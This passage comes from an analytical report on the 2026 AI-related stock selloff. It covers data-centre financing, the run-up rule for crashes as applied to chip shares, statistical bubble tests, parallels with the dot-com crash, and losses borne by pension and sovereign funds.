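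Some of these promises probably depend on each other. If Google orders equipment partly because Anthropic has promised to rent it, both companies report a commitment for the same equipment, so adding their totals would count some of the spending twice. But if Anthropic could not pay, Google would still owe its suppliers.

Companies have to repay borrowed money on schedule whether or not customers arrive. Edward Chancellor, a historian of financial bubbles who wrote part of Grantham's *Valuing AI* (2026), cites Reuters figures showing that yearly borrowing tied to AI and data centres rose from $166 billion in 2023 to $625 billion in 2025. Some of this debt is in publicly traded bonds. Private credit (loans from investment funds) and special-purpose vehicles (separate companies set up to own one project) are more opaque. A vehicle run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital paid for Meta's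 $30 billion Hyperion data centre, which kept the debt off Meta's balance sheet.

Fitzgerald describes how this works for Meta's projects in Louisiana and Texas. Meta puts up 20% of an expected $41 billion, and outside investors provide the rest, about $33 billion. Meta will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. If AI disappoints, the investors' losses will come slowly, when rents stop covering the loans or a tenant declines to renew. Lenders may then refuse new loans to the whole industry, including companies whose data centres are full.

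A supplier can also help to pay for its customer's purchases. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in AI developers that rent computing from them. Suppose a chipmaker invests $4 billion in a start-up, which then buys $10 billion of chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, but $4 billion of that was its own money. This can be sensible if the start-up grows, but if it fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

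Guarantees create the same problem, though no money changes hands at first. In June, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a vehicle that would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Broadcom, which helps Google develop the chips, was to protect most of the lenders against a fall in the chips' value. At the time, nobody had confirmed that the deal had closed. Under such an arrangement, Broadcom would have to pay the lenders just when a glut of chips was hurting its own sales.

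### CoreWeave, the most exposed kind of company

CoreWeave, which rents out chips and has borrowed heavily, depends more on AI than any hyperscaler does. It has no shopping site or search engine to bring in money if chip rents fall.

An example with invented figures shows how small a fall in rents could leave such a company unable to pay its lenders. It buys $10 billion of chips with $2 billion of its own money and an $8 billion loan at 9%, repaid over five years. The loan costs $2.06 billion a year and running the chips costs another $0.7 billion. If customers pay $3.5 billion a year in rent, the owners keep $0.74 billion, or 37% of the $2 billion they put in. They keep nothing if rents fall by just over a fifth, and the company cannot pay its lenders in full if rents fall by a quarter. A hyperscaler with the same chips and the same loan could cover the shortfall from its other profits.

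Long contracts protect a company like CoreWeave from falling rents, but only while its customers can pay. OpenAI signed large contracts with CoreWeave in 2025, so CoreWeave's revenue depends partly on OpenAI's. On 4 December CoreWeave's shares fell 12%, one and a half times as much as Nvidia's. In Tokyo, shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss within the day, Newsday reported. Share prices only reflect investors' guesses about who will suffer, but the pattern makes sense because the companies that fell hardest were those that had the most to lose if OpenAI missed its targets.

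## Whether AI shares met an economic definition of a bubble

It may take years to find out whether AI revenue will cover the cost of the data centres. Some economists instead look for bubbles using fixed rules based only on share prices. Under the best-known rule, chip shares had risen enough by October 2026 to have about a 50% chance of crashing. By 20 November, they had fallen almost far enough to meet the rule's definition of a crash.

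### Fama's challenge

Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, doubts that bubbles exist in any useful sense. He defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". By this definition, a big rise followed by a big fall is a bubble only if somebody could have predicted the fall. Histories of bubbles mostly cover booms that ended badly. Fama argues that, on average, shares do not earn unusually low returns after a large rise.

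Fama's test is narrower than asking whether prices are far above what future profits can justify. He would not call it a bubble if badly overpriced shares drifted down over many years.

### The run-up rule

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, took up the challenge by finding every large rise in a US industry's shares since 1928 and recording what came next. They count a run-up when an industry meets three conditions:

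- Its shares returned at least 100% over the past two years.
- They beat the whole market by at least 100 percentage points over the same two years.
- They returned at least 50% over the past five years.

The first condition excludes industries that held steady while the market fell, the second excludes those that rose with the rest of the market, and the third excludes recoveries from a slump. A crash is a fall of at least 40% within two years of the month when the industry first meets the conditions. The fall can start from any later peak in that period.

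The rule applies to industries with at least ten companies, not to single shares. The economists chose industries because most famous bubbles centred on a single industry, and because the whole US market has more than doubled in two years only three times since 1925, which is too few cases to study.

They found 40 run-ups, of which 21 crashed. In an ordinary two-year period, an industry crashed only 14% of the time.

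Fama was still mostly right about returns. After a run-up, industries gained 7% on average over the next year and nothing over two years, about the same as the market. Over the two years, industries that crashed lost 42%, while the others gained 46%. Health-care shares, for example, had more than doubled by April 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for three years. Even the industries that later crashed kept rising for another six months on average, gaining 30%, so an investor who sold at the first warning missed a large profit.

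The risk of a crash depends heavily on the size of the run-up. The table applies the same rule with different thresholds for the two-year rise. An industry must reach each threshold both outright and relative to the market.

| Two-year rise of at least | US run-ups | Crashed | Average return relative to the market, next two years | Crashed, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | +3% | 36% |
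| 75% | 77 | 36% | +1% | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 0% | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | −14% | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | −10% | 67% |

About 16 of the 21 industries that reached 125% crashed, compared with only about five of the 19 or so that reached 100% but not 125%. This comparison is rough, because the two-year period starts later at the higher threshold, but it suggests that the 53% figure comes mainly from the biggest booms.

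### Chip shares at their October high

The PHLX Semiconductor Index is the most convenient one for applying the rule to AI hardware. It closed at 13,217.82 on 6 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). The starting levels below are rounded.

| Condition | Starting level | Level on 6 October 2026 | Rise | Rise needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
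| Chip index, two years | About 5,200 | 13,217.82 | 154% | 100% |
| S&P 500, two years | About 5,750 | 7,818.93 | 36% | – |
| Chip index minus S&P 500 | – | – | 118 points | 100 points |
| Chip index, five years | About 3,300 | 13,217.82 | About 300% | 50% |

The index meets all three conditions, and would still have met them if it had started at 5,600. It is between the 100% and 125% rows of the earlier table.

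The index includes foreign companies such as TSMC, leaves out dividends and limits the weight of its largest members. Greenwood and his colleagues included dividends and weighted US companies fully by market value. Nvidia rose only 91% in two years, from about $125 in early October 2024 to its record close of $238.90. An index that gave Nvidia its full weight would have risen less by October 2026 and might have missed the second condition. It would also have shown a run-up earlier, because Nvidia's steepest rise came in 2023 and 2024.

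Ned Davis Research, a US firm that sells market analysis, applied the rule in December 2025. It found that chip shares met all three conditions and accounted for three of the nine industry groups that had ever done so in its records (ThinkAdvisor, 2025). *Chip Stocks Are In a Bubble. Here's More Good News* (Rivas, 2025) reported that the wider technology sector did not qualify.

The firm also applied the rule to individual companies. On 30 October 2025, 29 members of the S&P 500 met it, compared with 46 at the peak in 2000, according to Sherwood News' *Chip stocks are in a bubble, at least by this definition*. Ned Davis considered 18 of the 29 to be AI companies. Nvidia was the only Magnificent Seven company on the list.

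The chip index's performance in 2026 shows why Greenwood and his colleagues warn against betting on a crash. The index ended 2025 at 7,083.13, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). It then rose 87% by 6 October, almost three times the average gain before a crash in the historical record. Even at the close on 20 November, it was about 19% above its end-2025 level, so an investor who had sold at the end of 2025 was worse off than one who had held through the selloff.

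### The features that set crashes apart

A rule that is right about half the time is not much use alone, so Greenwood and colleagues compared the run-ups that crashed with those that did not. Four of the differences are easy to compare with the AI boom, including acceleration and volatility. Acceleration is the two-year return minus the first year's return, which shows how much of the rise came late. Volatility is the size of daily price swings, ranked against other shares from 0 to 100.

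| Feature at the time of the run-up | Crashed | Did not crash | AI shares in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 123 points | 91 points | About 127 points for the chip index on 6 October |
| Volatility rank, change over a year | +9 | −3 | Higher in parts of the market in January |
| Companies that issued at least 5% new shares | 34% | 22% | No published count for chipmakers |
| CAPE ratio of the whole market | 25.5 | 19.1 | About 40 in January |

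The acceleration figure of 127 percentage points (154 − 27) is based on an assumed index level of about 6,600 in early October 2025, which implies a 27% rise in the first year.

Acceleration is the clearest of these warning signs. The high CAPE ratio is weaker evidence, because it has been above 25 for most of the past decade without an industry crash every year. Share sales may suggest a lower risk of a crash for chipmakers, since Nvidia and Lam Research announced large buybacks in the autumn and the big share sales that worried Lamont came mostly from other kinds of company. Industries also crashed more often when their newer companies had risen faster than the older ones, and when share prices were high relative to book value.

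Neither fast sales growth nor trading volume helped to distinguish the industries that crashed after a run-up in share prices from those that did not. Almost every industry with a run-up had fast sales growth. This weakens a common defence of AI shares, that revenue was growing quickly. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year, but many industries that later crashed were also growing quickly when their shares peaked.

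In January 2026, Guo asked Greenwood to go through the signs for American public radio in *Are we in an AI bubble?* Greenwood thought AI shares were expensive, though less so than at the height of past bubbles. Volatility had risen in parts of the market, but he saw little acceleration in companies such as Microsoft and Meta. "I would say we're early bubble," he concluded, but stressed that none of the signs was certain.

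Chip shares accelerated mostly after that interview. The chip index gained 81% in the second quarter, its best quarter ever, according to Vested Finance's *Chip Stocks Just Had Their Best Quarter Ever* (2026). In early June it was 69% above its average over the previous 200 trading days, which commentators quoted by 24/7 Wall St. (2026) called unprecedented in 25 years. Greenwood would have had more reason to worry in October than in January, by his criteria.

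### Whether the fall was a crash

每日经济新闻 reported that the chip index was down 6% at 8,846.94 during trading on 20 November. It finished the day down 10.7%, which implies a close of about 8,400. That is 36% below its 6 October level. A 40% fall from that level would have taken it to 7,931.

| | Two-year rise to the October high | Fall from that high to the 20 November close |
|---|---|---|
| Chip index | 154% | About 36% |
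| Nvidia | About 91% | 47.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | About 56% | Less than 20% |

Nvidia fell far enough to count as a crash, but it had not risen enough in the previous two years to count as a run-up. Its price on 20 November was almost the same as in early October 2024. The two-year rule is not meant for single shares, but Nvidia did not meet Stolborg and Greenwood's rule for single shares either. That rule requires a share to double within six months, and Nvidia had gained only 62% in the whole year to early June. The Nasdaq 100 had neither risen enough to count as a run-up nor fallen enough to count as a crash.

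The result for the chip index is less clear, because 6 October may not have been its high for the year. Vested Finance's figures show it up 94% for the year at the end of June, which puts it at about 13,740. It fell 39% from that level to 20 November. If it closed above roughly 14,000 at any time in June, the fall was more than 40%. That is quite possible, since MSCI's separate group of AI hardware shares was up about 106% on 22 June.

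Greenwood and his colleagues, however, used monthly returns, which would miss a low in the middle of November. Ehsan (2026) reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* that chip shares lost more than 10% in both October and November, the first time since 2008 that they had done so two months in a row. But they recovered quickly at the end of November, and on 1 December the chip index closed at 9,883, 28% below its end-June level. Measured with monthly returns, the fall had not met the rule's definition of a crash.

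The chip index could still meet the definition. If the run-up first appeared in December 2025, the two-year period ends in December 2027. The index fell 6.4% on 4 December, a day after topping 10,000 (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). That left it at around 9,400, and a further drop of about 16% would put it 40% below its October level.

### A test for explosive prices

Two statisticians at Cornell University test for bubbles in a different way, by looking at the path of prices instead of the total rise. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, start from an equation of this kind:

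today's price = constant + δ × yesterday's price + effect of recent changes + random shock

If δ equals 1, the price moves at random, and its current level does not help predict the next change. If δ is greater than 1, the price tends to rise by more the higher it already is. With δ at 1.01 and no constant, a $100 share would be expected to gain $1 the next day and a $200 share $2. Such growth cannot continue for long, so statisticians treat it as a sign of a bubble.

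Older versions of the test assume that the typical size of random shocks stays constant. AI shares are more volatile in some months than in others, and a volatile month can look like explosive growth. The older test found a bubble in 11 of 12 large AI-related companies between 2022 and 2026, which Sarkar and Wells consider implausible. Their version allows the size of the shocks to change over time and found bubbles in six of the companies: Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron. They date a bubble only if the signal lasts at least two months.

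The signals for TSMC, Alphabet and Micron began in September and October 2025 and were still present when the data ended in spring 2026. Nvidia's had ended in 2024. The test detected no bubble in the Nasdaq index from 2020 to 2026, although it detected one in the late 1990s. Sarkar and Wells therefore see exuberance in particular companies, above all chipmakers, rather than in the market as a whole. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a review of several methods for detecting bubbles, likewise recommends judging each part of the AI industry separately.

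The evidence for individual companies is weaker than the list of six suggests. A price that moves at random would cross the threshold about 10% of the time, so roughly one of the twelve companies could appear on the list by chance. Micron was the only company whose entire margin of error for δ was above 1. The test can also miss bubbles. In simulations with a known bubble, it found the start in 64% to 98% of cases, depending on when the bubble began and ended.

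The test's bubble signal can end without a crash in the share price. Sarkar and Wells date the collapse of Nvidia's bubble to September 2024, but the shares reached $147 that November. The test also did not identify the companies that would fall most in the selloff. In the spring it signalled a bubble in Alphabet but not in Nvidia, yet by 20 November Nvidia had fallen so much further that Alphabet was worth more. Nvidia's leadership crisis, which no test based on past prices could have predicted, explains part of that difference. The data end before most of the chip index's record second quarter, so the finding of no bubble in the wider market does not cover the months just before the October high.

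### How often booms have reversed

A longer record of stock prices gives some reason for calm. *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) defines a bubble as a boom followed by a fall that erases the whole gain. Using monthly prices for 100 large US companies, the study counted three-year rises of various sizes and checked what happened to prices over the next five years.

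| Rise over three years | Times it occurred | Followed by another rise as large | Followed by a full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 394 | 144 | 50 |
| At least 75% | 158 | 30 | 29 |
| At least 100% | 65 | 7 | 10 |

The S&P 500 rose from about 4,300 to its October 2026 record in three years, a gain of a little over 80%, which puts it in the second row. In that row, prices boomed again about as often as they fully reversed, and usually did neither. A full reversal would take the S&P 500 back to about 4,300, or 45% below its record. By 20 November it had fallen 11.6%, about a quarter of that.

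Goetzmann and his colleagues write that booms led to further booms more often than to reversals at every threshold, but for the largest rises they count ten reversals and only seven further booms. Neither number means much, because the monthly periods overlap and a single event such as the crash of 1929 appears in dozens of them. The economists acknowledge that the ten reversals may come from only one or two separate episodes.

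They also repeated the run-up study on industries. Extending it to 2024 gave 48 booms, and applying it to data from 1871 to 1938 gave 52. In both samples, shares were roughly flat on average after a boom. Greenwood and his colleagues had designed the rule without the older data, so this is good support for the finding about average returns.

The two groups disagree about the risk of a crash. Goetzmann and his colleagues found that after an industry's share prices had doubled within a year, both a crash and another boom became more likely. They conclude that a boom is mostly a sign that an industry's prices swing widely in both directions. Greenwood and his colleagues had checked for this and found that a run-up raised the chance of a crash even among industries with similar past volatility. It did not raise the chance of another boom. Both views imply that an investor in chip shares in October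 faced a wide range of outcomes, but Greenwood's also implies that the range was tilted towards losses. The groups' different definitions of a boom may explain part of the disagreement.

### Few cases and no measure of value

The main statistical weakness of the run-up rule is its small sample. Even if the 40 run-ups were independent, the true crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 68%. But they were not independent, since four of the 21 crashes followed run-ups in 1928 and 1929, and five followed run-ups in 1999 and 2000. Grouped by date, the 21 crashes represent only about eight periods when the US market had something like a bubble that burst.

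Greenwood and his colleagues also chose their thresholds knowing how the famous booms had ended. They picked a 100% rise partly because it captures most of the episodes that historians call bubbles, and they admit that this threshold and the two-year period are somewhat arbitrary. Their results for 107 run-ups in 31 other countries give the finding some support, since about half of those also crashed, but many happened at the same time as the American ones, so they are not fully independent evidence.

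In *Discussion of "Bubbles for Fama"*, Richardson (2018) questioned whether such a run-up is a bubble and whether the later fall is a crash. Arithmetic supports his doubt, since an industry that doubles and then falls 40% is still 20% above where it started. On 20 November the chip index had lost about 60% of its two-year gain but was still about 60% above its October 2024 level.

The rule also doesn't measure what the shares are worth. Analysts expected chip companies' profits to more than double in a year, so much of the two-year rise in their share prices matched a rise in profits. Under the rule, a price rise backed by profits can look the same as one driven by irrational investors. Grantham's firm GMO defines a bubble as a price more than two standard deviations above its long-term trend after inflation, and this definition has the same weakness. By that measure, the whole US market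 had been in a bubble for a long time by January 2026, and it then rose to new records.

Measures that take value into account disagree. Econbrowser's *A Timely Note from Justin Fox* (2026) noted that the forward P/E and the CAPE ratio still pointed in opposite directions on 20 November. A Goldman Sachs estimate from October 2025 fell between the two. According to *AI Bubble*, an article from the Shanghai business school CEIBS, Goldman estimated that share prices implied implausibly fast dividend growth, though not as fast as in 2000. Lamont's 70% and the press index's 97% are also estimates of whether prices were too high, so they cannot be compared directly with the 53% crash rate, which measures how often crashes followed past run-ups.

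## Comparison with the dot-com crash

Investors looking for a precedent in November mostly chose the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when money poured into internet companies and the firms that built their networks. Both booms involved heavy spending on equipment, rising interest rates and a few very large stocks. They differed most in how fast prices rose and how much investors paid for each dollar of profit.

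### The Nasdaq Composite from 1995 to 2015

The Nasdaq Composite first closed above 1,000 in July 1995 and above 2,000 three years later. It doubled in the 13 months before its peak of 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000. On 9 October 2002 it closed at 1,114.11, down 78% from the peak and back to its early 1996 level. The S&P 500 lost 44% over the same period and the Dow 27%, according to AP (2013). The Nasdaq Composite did not close above its 2000 peak until 23 April 2015.

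The fall took 31 months, and three long rallies interrupted it.

| Period | Nasdaq Composite | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March to 23 May 2000 | 5,049 to 3,165 | −37% |
| To 17 July 2000 | 3,165 to 4,275 | +35% |
| To 4 April 2001 | 4,275 to 1,639 | −62% |
| To 22 May 2001 | 1,639 to 2,314 | +41% |
| To 21 September 2001 | 2,314 to 1,423 | −38% |
| To 4 January 2002 | 1,423 to 2,059 | +45% |
| To 9 October 2002 | 2,059 to 1,114 | −46% |

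Validea's *20% Nasdaq Gain Doesn’t Equal A Bull Market* calls the rally of April and May 2001 the most famous of its kind. The rebound between 20 November and 1 December 2026 was much smaller, at 9.6%.

Large one-day gains are also a poor guide to whether a selloff has ended. After the 6.5% jump of 23 November, the German article *NASDAQ nach der Huang-Rally* (2026) warned that such jumps are often a bad sign. In *NASDAQ tries to shake off bear market with big rally*, Mould (2022) counted 52 days during the dot-com crash on which the Nasdaq gained at least 3.6%. The index made its largest one-day gain ever, 14.2%, on 3 January 2001 and then fell another 57%.

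Validea's *Don't Get Fooled Again By the Nasdaq* cites Bespoke Investment Group figures showing that rallies of at least 10% after a losing year generally preceded another year of gains. The exception was 2001, when four such rallies failed.

### Prices and profits at the top

| | March 2000 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite, gain over five years | More than 500% | About 90% |
| Nasdaq Composite, gain over 13 months | About 100% | About 25% |
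| CAPE ratio of US shares | 43.5 | 40 (in January) |
| Forward P/E of the S&P 500 | About 24 | About 19 |
| Price of the leading supplier, relative to expected profit | Cisco, more than 100 times | Nvidia, about 17 times |
| Revenue growth of the leading supplier | Cisco, more than 50% | Nvidia, 103% |
| Ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 | About 27% | 40% (in late November) |

The CAPE figures come from Edward Chancellor's part of Grantham's *Valuing AI*. The two markets look similar on CAPE, but the 2026 market was clearly cheaper relative to expected profits. This difference is partly recent, because profits rose faster than prices after December 2025. That month, Mackintosh wrote in *The Eerie Parallels Between AI Mania and the Dot-Com Bubble* that nearly every measure, including the forward P/E, made US shares look the most expensive since the dot-com years.

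Mackintosh saw the size of the price gains as a big difference between the two booms. The chip designer Qualcomm rose 2,620% in 1999, while the best-performing large stocks of 2025 tripled or quadrupled. The chip index's record quarter in 2026 narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Cisco, which made the routers that direct internet traffic, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Nvidia was the most valuable in October 2026, and it was growing about twice as fast as Cisco had been, with a price-to-earnings ratio less than a fifth of Cisco's. This is the best argument against the comparison with the dot-com crash, but it depends on Nvidia's customers continuing to buy. Revenue at Ciena, which sold equipment for fibre-optic networks, fell 81%, from $1.6 billion to $300 million, when telecoms companies stopped ordering, according to Fortune (2025). If Nvidia's profits fell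 by the same percentage, its October share price would be about 90 times earnings, close to Cisco's ratio.

### Fibre then, data centres now

Telecoms companies invested more than $500 billion in the five years after a 1996 law opened up their industry, mostly with borrowed money. They justified the spending by saying that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. Chancellor recounts that the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and a colleague at AT&T Labs found at the time that it was doubling only once a year. Over three years, traffic that doubles every hundred days grows by a factor of about 2,000, compared with eight if it doubles every year.

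Fortune reports that 85% to 95% of the fibre laid in the 1990s was still unused four years after the crash. Shares in Corning, the largest maker of optical fibre and now an AI stock, fell from nearly $100 to about $1.

So far AI data centres do not show the kind of glut that fibre networks did. Rents for old chips were rising in the autumn, whereas unused fibre earned nothing. But a glut of chips would be harder to recover from, because a chip that sits idle for five years has probably lost most of its value. Fibre could stay in the ground for a decade and still be useful once traffic grew.

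AI funding has become more like that of the telecoms boom as hyperscalers rely less on their own cash. In October Dario Perkins, chief macro strategist at the research firm TS Lombard, argued that further growth in spending now depends on borrowing. 华尔街见闻's *AI崩盘终极推演* (2026), which reports his analysis, adds that some newer cloud companies pay interest of up to 15%.

Suppliers also helped finance their customers' purchases in both booms. The telecoms equipment makers Nortel and Lucent lent money to customers, booked the sales at once and took losses when those customers defaulted. In 2025 Nvidia committed $100 billion to OpenAI, which buys its chips. The risk is similar, but Nvidia was buying a stake that could rise in value if OpenAI succeeds, whereas a lender can earn only interest.

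AI developers have far more revenue than most dot-coms had, but Perkins doubts that it is reliable. He estimates that 1% of customers provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and that most of those customers are loss-making start-ups funded by venture capital. If so, a shortage of venture capital would also reduce the developers' sales.

### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve was raising interest rates at both stock market peaks. It raised its benchmark rate from 4.75% to 6.5% between June 1999 and May 2000, and had made one increase by October 2026. Ten-year Treasury yields peaked before shares in both cases, at about 6.8% in January 2000 and 5.31% on 5 October 2026.

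Chancellor notes that bubbles often collapse after rates rise. According to 虎嗅网, Sharma agrees but thinks bond investors now matter more than central banks because governments owe so much.

The Fed cut its main interest rate to 1.75% during the dot-com crash in 2001, but the Nasdaq Composite still lost 21% that year. With inflation above 3%, the Fed has less room to cut now than it had then.

### The first two months

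The Nasdaq Composite fell much faster in the dot-com crash than in 2026. By 14 April 2000, five weeks after its peak, it had lost 34%, including 25% in a single week. After two months it was down about 33%. In 2026 it was down 18.1% at its November low and 12.4% on 4 December, just under two months after its record high.

The S&P 500 had fallen about 11% from its record by mid-April 2000, compared with 11.6% in 2026. The Nasdaq Composite fell only about half as far in 2026, but the S&P 500 fell by a similar amount because technology companies are now a larger part of it.

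Mark Hulbert's MarketWatch column *Has the tech bubble burst?* (30 October 2026) found the first three weeks disturbingly similar to those of the dot-com crash. Hulbert wrote that the Nasdaq Composite had been "relatively flat" for three weeks after its 2000 high, and that it was now 5.1% below its record. Both descriptions look too mild, and correcting them makes his parallel closer. The index was down 9% by 31 March 2000, and the 748-point (2.9%) loss he reports for 30 October 2026 implies a close roughly 9% below the record.

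Hulbert saw one hopeful difference from the dot-com crash. In the three weeks after the 2000 peak, the investment newsletters he tracks recommended holding more shares, but in October 2026 they told readers to sell almost everything. He considers this caution a good sign because market tops usually come with stubborn optimism. The index still lost about another 10% by 20 November.

### Who made the comparison in November

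*Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (Mackintosh, The Wall Street Journal, 22 November 2026) compares the share-price falls of seven technology companies that were prominent in both periods, measured from each year's high. Intel had lost 60% by the end of 2000 and 64% in 2026, Micron 63% and 53%, and Nvidia 62% and 48%. The average for all seven was 52% in 2000 and 51% in 2026.

All seven companies survived, so the list leaves out the worst losses of 2000. The match also gives little indication of what comes next, because the Nasdaq Composite fell another 55% after the end of 2000. Mackintosh thought the main difference so far was that the dot-com crash led to a recession, which hurt other industries and caused another deep selloff in 2001. *WSJ нашла сходство между падением акций ИИ-компаний и крахом доткомов* (Шафирко, 2026) reports Mackintosh's warning that cuts in AI investment could bring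 a repeat.

In a note of 18 November, reported by 金融界, Perkins used the comparison to dispute the view that the selloff was a correction in a sound boom. He warned that strong demand, heavy capital spending and rising profits did not mean the danger had passed, since investors had been just as hopeful early in the 2000 crash. He is right that good profits are weak evidence of safety at this stage, but the same argument would apply to any fall in a growing industry, including the many that ended quickly.

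Others were more doubtful. South (2026), in *Is Nvidia the Next Cisco?*, contrasted Nvidia's excellent quarter with the 41% fall in its shares over a month. The German article *Parallelen zu DotCom* (2026) described both parallels with 2000 and "decisive differences", and asked whether 1998 was a closer match. The Nasdaq Composite fell almost 30% between July and October 1998, a larger fall than in 2026, and then more than tripled by March 2000.

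Richard Clode, a fund manager at Janus Henderson, had rejected the comparison in January. In Fortune (2026) he argued that share prices rise beyond what profits justify when nobody debates valuations, and investors were debating them constantly. Mackintosh had already answered this point in December 2025, noting that people argued about a bubble throughout 1999 while prices kept rising.

### Chancellor's missing signs

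Chancellor's comparison goes back to the British railway boom of the 1840s. He uses ten features of technology manias that the investor Alasdair Nairn identified, including easy credit, abandoned valuation standards, too much investment and fraud. In January 2026 he concluded that AI was a bubble, though three of these features were still largely missing: a wave of public listings, exposed fraud and a shakeout in which weak companies fail. Grantham separately listed three signs of a market top that he could not yet see.

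| Missing in January 2026 | By 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI companies list their shares (Chancellor) | Appeared, but in a few giant listings |
| Fraud comes to light (Chancellor) | Investigations, but no proven accounting fraud at Nvidia |
| Weak companies fail and price wars begin (Chancellor) | Price cuts, but no failure comparable with WorldCom |
| The most speculative shares collapse (Grantham) | Appeared |
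| Shares in solid companies do much better than the market (Grantham) | Partly |
| The broad market rises more slowly (Grantham) | Unclear, as it set a record and then fell |

The clearest change is in listings. In January most AI companies were raising money privately. Anthropic has since gone ahead with a record IPO despite a large net loss, and Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) uses that contrast to sum up the whole argument about AI. OpenAI, however, has postponed its own listing to 2027, according to 华尔街见闻.

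By 17 November, CoreWeave's shares had fallen more than 73% from their 2025 high. This sign was already partly present in January, although Grantham suggested it was absent. Chancellor noted in the same document that CoreWeave's shares had halved.

Fraud is the hardest to check because it is usually discovered after prices fall. Chancellor pointed instead to legal but generous accounting. Meta had lengthened the assumed life of its servers from 3 years in 2020 to 5.5 in 2025, and Google and Microsoft had lengthened theirs from 3 to 6. These changes raise reported profits now.

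More of the signs are present than in January, but they have proved unreliable before. Grantham saw "all the classic signs" in 2021, and the bear market of 2022 ended when ChatGPT revived technology shares. Chancellor's hunch that the investment boom was nearly over was also premature, as the hyperscalers spent far more in the first nine months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

### The limits of one case

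A single crash cannot show how often such crashes happen, and other precedents had different outcomes. *The Nasdaq-100 Is Doing Something It Did Only in 2000 and 2018* (Phillips, 2026) found that a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 had fallen 10% from a record three times in 2026, as it had in only two earlier years, 2000 and 2018. Shares fell for two more years after 2000 but recovered strongly after 2018. Fortune (2020) reported that the fastest Nasdaq corrections since 1980 were followed by double-digit gains within a year, except in 2000, when the index lost almost 59%.

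AI shares could also fall heavily without repeating the crash of 2000. *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* (Randall, 2026) described research in August that found a serious risk of a correction whether or not prices were speculative.

Nor does the success of a technology protect the people who buy its shares early. Cisco is a good example because it did well as a business. It earned about $0.36 a share in its 2000 financial year and $2.55 in 2025, seven times as much. Its share price was about $80 in March 2000 and about $80 again in December 2025:

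- March 2000: $0.36 × 222 = $80
- December 2025: $2.55 × 31 = $80

Cisco's valuation multiple fell by a factor of seven, which cancelled out 25 years of growth. Someone who bought at the peak earned only dividends, which Cisco began paying in 2011, while US consumer prices nearly doubled.

Amazon's shares fell more than 90% in the crash, so anyone who bought at the top needed them to grow more than tenfold to break even. They eventually did much better than that. But investors in 2000 could not know that Amazon would survive and that Pets.com, an online shop it had backed, would close within a year of its IPO. The boom may have benefited later companies and their customers most. *Don't Fight the AI Bubble. Even Cisco Eventually Won* points out that the networks built in the 1990s became the backbone of the next generation of internet businesses.

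Nvidia's shareholders are unlikely to lose money in quite the way Cisco's did, because Nvidia's valuation multiple in October had much less room to fall. If buyers at the October high wait decades to recover their money, it will more likely be because Nvidia's profits did not last.

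## Who held the shares and how losses spread

Many people who lost money in the selloff owned AI stocks through a pension or an index fund and had never chosen to buy one. Funds with quite different names often held the same companies. Asian shares had been falling since June, so the losses did not simply spread outwards from New York.

### Households, foreign investors and sovereign funds

In the Federal Reserve's 2022 household survey, 58% of American families owned shares, mostly through funds and retirement accounts. The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade body, put total US retirement savings at $45.8 trillion in mid-2025, though only part of that was in shares. It also estimated that index funds held about 18% of US shares at the end of 2023. These groups overlap, since many retirement accounts consist of index funds.

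Foreign investors held about $17 trillion of US shares in June 2024, according to a US Treasury survey. If those holdings had tracked the S&P 500, they would have grown to about $24 trillion by 6 October 2026 and then lost about $2.8 trillion by 20 November. A large part of the loss on US shares therefore fell on investors outside the United States.

Sovereign funds, which invest on behalf of governments, are among these foreign owners. The largest, Norway's, owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so its portion of a $9 trillion world loss would be roughly $135 billion. More than half of the 90 sovereign funds surveyed by the investment firm Invesco named market concentration as their main worry about AI investments, according to a September Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

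### Public pension funds

US state and local government pension plans had $6.49 trillion invested in 2025 and more than 37 million members, according to the Census Bureau (2026). On 4 November, the day before the first big fall, the non-profit Equable Institute estimated that these funds had held between $578.1 billion and $706.6 billion in AI-related companies on 30 June.

Ehsan (2026), in *State Pension Funds Have at Least $578 Billion Riding on Tumbling AI*, breaks down the upper figure of about $706 billion. It consists of about $396 billion in shares that 24 of the 25 largest funds reported directly, an estimated $180 billion in shares that funds did not report in detail, and about $130 billion in private equity and corporate debt. Chief Investment Officer's *When Tech Firms’ AI Exposure Increases, So Do Public Pensions’* attributes the whole range to the 25 largest funds. That looks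 like a mistake, because the ends of the range are 9% and 11% of $6.42 trillion, which is close to the assets of all state and local funds.

The totals depend on a generous list of about 50 companies. It includes Apple, which fell only 1.5% on 5 November and was the funds' second-largest holding on the list, at $42.5 billion. Nvidia was the largest, at $47.3 billion. If the funds kept all their Nvidia shares, they lost about $17.6 billion on them between 30 June, when the price was $200.09, and 20 November. That loss was small relative to the funds' total assets, at a little under 0.3%.

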